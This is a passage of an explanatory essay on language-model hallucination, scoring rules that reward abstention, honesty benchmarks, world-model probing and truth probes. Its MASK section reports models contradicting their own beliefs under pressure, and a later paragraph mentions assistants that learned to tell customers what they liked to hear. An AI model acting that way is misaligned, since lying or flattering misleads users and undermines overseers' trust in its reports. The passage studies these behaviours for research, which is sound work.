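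The theorem covers base models and doesn't show that finished products must hallucinate, as the database with a calculator demonstrates. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one of the earlier bounds, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds a further assumption. It derives new lower bounds to complement the old ones.

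### Making "I don't know" pay

Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers choose between models and methods partly by their benchmark scores, which often reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

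Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which a model should answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than the threshold t, so answering raises the expected score only in that case. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 and the expected score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) The table shows how the threshold affects the expected score of two answers.

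| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

Teachers have long used penalties of this kind, and so have hallucination researchers. What is newer in the proposal is telling the model the rule and adding it to benchmarks developers already care about. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues called questions that state the rule "open rubric". They illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

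Scoring choices can also change rankings in practical work. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 230 financial questions, then deducted points for claims that the agent's record of its work did not support and that outside evidence refuted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in an agent program called Pi, lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Neighbouring ranks may not differ significantly.

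An error penalty encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure, but to abstain at the right moments, the model must distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that current models can do this well enough. They point out that a calibrated model may still lack discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

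Yona and colleagues reviewed studies that mostly report AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it was negligible only at 0.95 or above.

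Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't do much better, though a better confidence signal would weaken that conjecture. They suggest that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would keep useful guesses available, but Archive would still name the old mayor with full confidence.

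Penalties can also cause problems when developers use them as a training reward rather than a test score. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that answers with probability a and otherwise abstains. Training changes a at a rate proportional to a(1 − a). If the model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers a. At a = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, but at a = 0.01 it is about 0.01, so learning almost stops. The usual safeguard, which pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, weakens by the same factor. The model can then answer almost nothing for a very long time, even though it would score higher by answering some questions.

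The theory also leaves open how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but don't separate them empirically. Better scoring addresses only the rewards for guessing. It has no effect on Archive, which assigns 95% confidence to the old mayor's name and will give it whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.9.

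### Falsehoods learned from people

TruthfulQA drew attention to errors that a model makes because it has learned its training text well. Lin and colleagues called a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it highly likely. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which repeats something people write. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), but it made that error because it had failed to learn multiplication. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors like the multiplication one and produce more imitative falsehoods.

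TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. For 437 of these, questions that GPT-3 consistently got right were filtered out. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

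This trend didn't last. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that as models grew still larger, they later did better on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA remains important mainly for the concept of imitative falsehoods. Training a model not to repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA improves its answers, but doesn't show how it will handle a new popular error.

### Honesty under pressure

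A high score on TruthfulQA doesn't show that a model is honest either, since a model that can give the true answer may still give a false one when it has a reason to. Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt encourages a false statement, for instance by having the model write a press release for a client with something to hide. Other prompts contain neutral questions about the same proposition. If the model's answers to these questions agree, the researchers treat them as its belief.

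The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if what it says under pressure contradicts that belief.

Of the models listed, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%, while GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. None of them stated its belief under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Telling a model to be honest helped only a little, raising the honesty score of the small Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points.

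These labels are imperfect. A language model extracted the claims from the answers, and the final verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o outside its role whether it had lied, its reply matched their verdict 83.6% of the time. Some prompts also ask for a false text, so a model that "lies" may be obeying the user rather than trying to deceive him.

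Newer models score much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top honesty score is 96.3%, compared with 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking and 60.1% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the honesty score is the share of cases in which a model didn't lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases without a stable belief. Scale Labs estimates that such cases make up roughly 25 to 35% of the total across models. If that range holds for the top models, they plainly state what they believe in perhaps 60 to 70% of cases. According to the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a model that evaded every question would have a lying rate of zero, and lies of omission count as evasion.

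Archive could get a perfect honesty score on a question about the mayor, because it would give the old name both under pressure and in a neutral conversation. Training for honesty is also difficult because the people or programs that judge the reports can be fooled.

### Where suppression is enough

For many purposes a system like Archive is good enough. The boiling point of water and the plot of *Hamlet* won't change before its next update, and a system that already answers questions about them correctly gains nothing by looking them up. People relied for centuries on printed encyclopedias, which didn't reflect anything that changed after they went to press.

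Suppression is also easy to add. A company that rents a model and can't retrain it can still use the agreement filter, which takes two more calls to the model per question. Looking everything up takes time too, and may bring in errors from the pages it finds, which later checks of claims against sources have to deal with. Suppression is also easy to measure, because a developer can count errors and abstentions before and after a change. Testing whether answers follow the facts is harder, because it requires facts that have changed or a convincing way to simulate the change.

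Withholding a doubtful answer is often right when an error could hurt someone. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift. An assistant that isn't sure of the limit should tell the user to read the plate in the lift.

The case is weaker for timetables, prices and office holders, which change often and without warning. An encyclopedia prints its year of publication, so a reader who opens a 1998 edition in 2026 knows not to rely on it for the current mayor's name. An assistant's answer usually has no such date. Adding one would be easy and would let the user decide when to look elsewhere.

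## Do language models model the world or only text?

An assistant that looks up the new mayor's name still has to work out what follows from it. If the deputy became mayor on Monday, her old post is vacant, even if the county's list still names her as deputy. To infer this, a system needs a representation of offices, the people who hold them and what changes when someone moves between them. A world model is an internal representation of states of affairs and how they change that a system can use to predict and infer.

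*From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. Every language model meets this purely formal definition, because the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of a token, and the rule appends that token. But the world it models in this sense is made of text. The dispute is about whether the network also contains states that stand for offices, streets or planets.

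Researchers look for such states with three kinds of test. In a decoding test, they train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read off a fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In an intervention test, they alter the activations so that the probe reads off a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match. In a coherence test, they check whether the network's outputs still fit a single state of the world when circumstances change, for example when a street is closed. A network can pass one test and fail another. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) requires a world model to be both decodable and causally involved in the predictions, while other researchers care mainly about coherence.

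### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on such lists. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network received no rules and no information about the board's layout. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

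The researchers then tried to decode the position. A probe with one hidden layer, applied to the best layer of the network, misidentified the state of a square (black, white or empty) only 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% even on the trained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

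*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the decoding result to a discovery during a game of Othello. Something has been calling out legal moves in your game, and you find that it has also laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the exact position on your board. The grid might still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing the calls. You could test this by moving a seed and checking whether the next call changes accordingly.

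Li and colleagues did the equivalent by altering the activations until the probe read one square differently. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered position, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game contained such a position, so the network can't have been repeating what usually came next.

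This is strong evidence, but only about a toy world whose state is fully determined by the moves. Results for chess are less encouraging. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used an adversary to search for legal sequences of chess moves that would lead a network to predict an illegal one. The adversary found such sequences for every network, and the board positions decoded by probes had only a limited causal connection with the predictions.

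### Places, dates and boxes

Researchers have also applied the decoding test to ordinary language models. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fed in one name at a time, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted a linear regression to predict either latitude and longitude or a date from them. According to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), the place names came from the whole world, the United States and New York City, and the models represented their locations linearly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the smallest of these models with 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. It fitted its probes on half of the names and tested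 them on the other half.

A probe can place towns it was not fitted on only if the model's activations already arrange towns roughly as a map does. Llama 2 learned this arrangement from text alone, presumably because people tend to mention a lake together with the towns around it. But decoding the arrangement doesn't show that the model uses it when someone asks for directions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* separates having a representation from using it. The researchers gave models a random walk through a hidden network of points named after fruits, then set a different task about the same network. Models that had built a representation of the network did not necessarily use it for the new task, but worked examples in the prompt led them to do so.

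A model may also work without keeping a running record of the world. In a standard test, a text describes which objects are in which boxes and then how they are moved. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend not to update all the boxes after each move. When a question names a box, they work out its contents from the relevant sentences. This is a good way to answer the question, but it means that a researcher who looks for the whole scene in the activations may not find it.

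According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026), a 2023 study found that models trained purely on text failed this test completely, even with 175 billion parameters. The 2026 paper reports entity tracking in models with fewer than one billion parameters, at a level above human performance on natural stories.

### Taxi routes without a street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, 1,000 rows and no winner, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet it contains no information about the board.

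Their main experiment used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers generated routes between these points on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained separate networks on shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

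To test coherence, the researchers chose pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same directions are legal after both routes, so a network with a street map should accept the same continuations for each. They also chose pairs of routes that lead to different situations, and measured how many of the continuations that are legal after only one route the network correctly identified. Finally, they replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether it still produced a valid route.

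| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decodable | Same place treated alike | Different situations told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| With traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks almost always predict legal turns, and a linear probe can usually decode where the taxi is. But at least nine times out of ten, the networks trained on shortest paths treat two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Replacing just 1% of turns reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid to 69%.

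Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's directions imply. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added others only when the directions required them. The map from the random-walk network has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, since correct routes corrupted at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

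The paper presents the strange map and the failed detours as connected, but the map it prints comes from the network that handles detours well. At least in this experiment, an incoherent map did not make a network fragile. The networks that broke down had trained only on efficient routes, so their data never showed a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. A driver with a map could have coped anyway, which is a fair reason to say these networks lacked one. The variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. The researchers found the same in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their coherence tests and handled detours, while one trained on championship games failed at both.

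They also tested general-purpose language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But two sets of clues that leave the same seating plans possible should also allow the same further clues, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of this.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can predict planets' positions well without learning why the planets move as they do. In the 17th century, Kepler described orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation later explained the orbits and made it possible to solve other problems, such as finding the force on a planet. That force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

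The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output forces. If the network had already been working with masses and distances, it should have needed few examples, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions in each of five larger samples and found a different one each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

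In the same paper, Othello networks did worse than the earlier experiments suggested. After further training to output the whole board, they often got discs wrong, yet the boards they produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the next move. This doesn't contradict the intervention experiments, because a probe detects information in the activations, while further training tests whether the network uses that information in a new task.

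In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. After training, the vectors still gave only a rough map of space (R² of about 0.86), and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues fed in coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, the network fitted ellipses as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

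The same type of network can therefore learn either a curve or a law, depending on how it receives the data. None of the changes involves gravity, but the researchers knew that in Newton's physics an object's next position depends only on its last few. Nobody has a comparable list of design choices for modeling offices, prices or a customer's intentions.

### Tests of newer models

Most of these experiments used small, specially trained networks. Current language models reason at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their results on some spatial tasks. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), GPT-5 found a valid path on every fully visible grid map. GPT-4o succeeded on 80% of the easy maps and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all of them, but neither succeeded on any of the medium or hard ones.

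Other tasks remain difficult, and the ranking of models changes from task to task. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) reports that when agents explored a map and then answered questions about it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 79%, while GPT-5.2 generally scored below 50%. GPT-5.2 also scored 50% on a visualisation task in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), where people score about 79%. Both models are from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

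*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well players learn an unfamiliar world rather than what they already know. Its 43 small grid worlds have unfamiliar rules, and players can explore each world before answering questions about hidden parts, changed rules or plans. The 517 human participants outperformed five leading reasoning models in every world. People also used a larger share of their actions to reset the world, much as an experimenter repeats a trial.

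Even the newest models can write a simulation that runs well but represents the wrong world. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked language models to write explicit models of games, including their states and rules. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed validity checks, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference game. The most common mistake was adding structure the game didn't have. For open-ended situations, 10 of Claude's 11 programs involved chance, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exact agreement is a demanding standard, and two different models of an open-ended situation could both be reasonable. But a user who received only one of these programs wouldn't know that another system had built a different kind of world from the same description.

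Keeping a world consistent over time is harder still. In *World Agent* (2026), language models had to update a simulated world as a story went on and predict what would happen next from partial information. All eight models scored steadily lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all were weakest at checking causal relations. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes two ways long predictions go wrong: small errors grow with each step, and different real situations become indistinguishable inside the model. The taxi networks made roughly the opposite of this second error by treating a single intersection as several.

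### What a reliable agent must encode

There is also a mathematical argument that some systems must have world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent, meaning any procedure that chooses actions from a goal and from what has happened so far. Its environment satisfies four assumptions:

- it has finitely many states and at least two actions;
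- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time;
- the agent sees the full state.

A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the theorem guarantees that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

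√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot presses a lift button that sometimes fails. Its first action must commit it to one of two goals: the button works at most 30 times in the next 100 presses, or it works more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so its choice shows whether the button works more or less than about 30% of the time. Repeating the choice with 31, 32 and so on shows where the robot switches, which gives the approximate probability. The proof uses either-or choices of this kind.

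For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 when n = 11, 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. Longer goals also make up for a high failure rate. For δ = 0.9, the maximum error is about 0.07 when n = 1,001.

The assumption that the agent does reasonably well on every goal is strong, though the proof needs only a small subset of the goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

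If a system reliably completes long and varied tasks in an environment like this, its choices must therefore encode how the environment responds to its actions, even if its designers didn't build in an explicit model. Success at one long task isn't enough to show this, because an agent could have memorised a fixed series of steps, such as those for completing a booking form. Few real environments meet the assumptions. A software agent doesn't see everything that happens on a server, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't observe.

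The theorem also leaves out much of the world. An agent that runs trains has to encode what happens when it changes a signal, but it needn't encode the year the line opened. Rare events may also be missing. If P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.015, so the estimate could be zero. Richens and colleagues prove that when the agent's next action must achieve the goal, even an optimal agent's choices need not contain any information about the probabilities. Answering a single factual question is closer to this case than to a task with 100 steps. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or that its statements agree with what its choices encode.

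### What makes the words about anything?

If someone trained the Othello network on the same games but named the 60 squares after fruits, it would develop the same internal board. What makes either board represent Othello rather than some other process with the same structure?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will find only more Chinese words for every word they look up. Harnad argued that some symbols must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, through abilities such as recognising a horse on sight.

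The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted this to language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A writes about building a coconut catapult, it replies with a vague compliment that A accepts. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

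Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words can refer to things because of their history. In an example that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) retells, Lucy's only belief about the mathematician Peano is false, but she still refers to him when she uses his name because she got it from a community that uses it for him. Language models get their words from text that people wrote about real things, and this connection may be enough for the models' words to refer to those things.

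On this view, the octopus's words refer to things. It got the word "coconut" from people who handle coconuts, so if it writes that a coconut has fallen, it has written something about coconuts, which is false if none fell. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that Lucy intends to refer to the person others call Peano, and that a system without intentions has no such link. The octopus presumably has some intentions, so it is easier to argue that its words refer than that a language model's do. But whether they refer makes no difference to A's trouble with the bear. Reference determines what would make a sentence true, and the octopus can refer to bears while sending false or useless advice about them. Reference does matter for anyone who accuses chatbots of stating falsehoods, since a string of words that isn't about anything can't be false.

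Coelho Mollo and Millière look at the system's internal states instead of its words. According to the summary of their argument in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), those states can be about the world if they have the right causal history, even in a model trained only on text. Training on human feedback strengthens this connection to the world, although they think some models achieve it in limited domains without such training.

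While the octopus only listens, its states need to match the messages, and it is unaffected by whether they match coconuts. That can change once it has replaced B. If A follows its advice and reports that the catapult fell apart, and the octopus revises its guesses, its states come to depend on how wood and rope behave. The octopus could gain grounding for catapults this way, but it would still have no grounding for bears when the bear arrives.

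How well this reply applies to real systems depends on where the feedback comes from. Raters who check a claim before they reward it connect the model to the facts. But the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on customer satisfaction became more closely tied to what customers liked to hear. Running a program and rewarding the correct result connects the model more directly, at least to how computers behave. The octopus also resembles current systems less than those of 2020, because many now take in images and can look things up.

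### Predicting representations instead of text

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks predicting text is the wrong way to build a system that understands the world. People write down little of what an infant learns by watching things fall, roll and collide, so he wants machines to learn this from video and from their own actions. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises his proposal, in which an agent learns to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, and uses those predictions to plan.

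His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If a camera films a cup on a table with leaves moving outside the window, a system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to account for every leaf. A JEPA first turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts only the next embedding. Since the leaves are hard to predict and don't affect the cup, training favours embeddings that leave them out.

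The version in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) has an encoder E, which produces the embeddings, and a predictor P. If o is what the robot observes before an action a, and o′ is what it observes afterwards, training minimises the average of

‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what actually happened. An encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every frame the same embedding, which would make the encoder useless. R(E) penalises this collapse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

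To plan, the robot also encodes a picture of the goal, such as the cup on a shelf. It simulates many series of actions by applying P repeatedly, picks the series whose final embedding is closest to the goal's, carries out the first action and then looks again. Predicting a single embedding is a drawback because several futures may be possible. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that some JEPAs therefore give the predictor an extra variable, whose values stand for different futures.

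The main result so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on video and then on a modest amount of robot data. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), it let robots handle objects without training on the specific task. Searching through sequences of actions takes it about 16 seconds per action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), which is slow but much faster than the roughly 4 minutes taken by a planner that generates video. *GURU* (2026) describes a systematic study of encoders, predictors and planners that produced a combination that outperformed two strong baselines on both simulated and real robot data.

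*GURU* reports that a JEPA provably recovers the variables that drive the system it observes, under certain assumptions about noise and with a suitable penalty against collapse. Researchers have also identified where this guarantee fails. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that connects a JEPA's training error with how much worse its plans are than the best ones. But *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning performance of recent JEPA systems "promising yet still limited".

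These results support prediction in embedding space for controlling robots. They don't establish LeCun's negative claim about text, and the Othello network is a small counterexample to the most general form of that claim. His argument is more convincing for physical facts that people rarely write down. A JEPA trained on camera images starts with the kind of connection to the world that Harnad asked for, but it has no words, so it can't tell anyone where the cup is. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes one such system, VLA-JEPA, which trains a JEPA-style world model as part of a robot controller that takes instructions in language.

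## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

A network can store roughly where American towns are without judging whether particular sentences are true, such as marking "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Germany" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say that a model represents truth internally if it tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses the tags to work out what to output. If researchers could read these tags, they could compare them with the model's answers, even on questions the researchers can't answer themselves.

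### Training a truth probe

The usual way to look for a tag is to train a probe on sentences with known truth values. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each sentence through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, where the model has taken in the whole sentence. They did this at each of the model's 32 layers, the successive steps of its computation. After subtracting the average over the training sentences, they had a list of numbers h for each sentence and layer. The probe turns this list into a probability:

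p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, and w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training on 1,116 of the sentences adjusts the weights until true sentences tend to score high and false ones low, and the other 478 are for testing. The language model doesn't change. Researchers call w a truth direction because the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the sentence is true.

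The probe's AUROC (the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one) was almost 1 on the city sentences from the fourth layer on. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had already reported in 2023 that a small neural network could separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that a weighted sum of the activations could do it too. Poulis and colleagues write that the direction Marks and Tegmark found also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

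Other probes predict errors in the model's own answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who found that the signal of an error is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in a sentence about the Australian capital. Their probes generalised poorly from one set of questions to another.

### Finding truth without labels

All these probes need labels, so someone has to know which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question answered "Yes" and x⁻ is the question answered "No". The two statements produce different activations because they end in different words and only one of them is true. To remove the effect of the ending, the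 researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No".

They then trained a probe p, of the same form as above, to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term measures consistency. Since exactly one of the two statements is true, their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence by penalizing the lower probability for being far from 0. The probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in this example.

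The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

The researchers tested the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and common sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this test's evidence that the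 probe can be right when the output is wrong comes from a single model.

Low loss doesn't show that the probe has found truth. Suppose a model's activations encode which answer most people would give. A probe that outputs 1 for the popular answer and 0 for the other has zero loss, even on the question of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The same holds for any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair, provided the probe can read it from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as an example, and note that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the statements, and the next most prominent one need not be the model's knowledge.

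### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- accuracy: what the probe reads off is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer;
- coherence: the readings fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence;
- uniformity: the same way of reading works across different subjects;
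- use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy is the easiest requirement to meet, and the city probes clearly meet it. To interpret someone who speaks an unknown language, we would start with plain facts, such as whether it is raining. Researchers likewise have to test probes on settled facts. But settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to find online, so high accuracy on them can't show whether a probe detects truth or one of these other properties.

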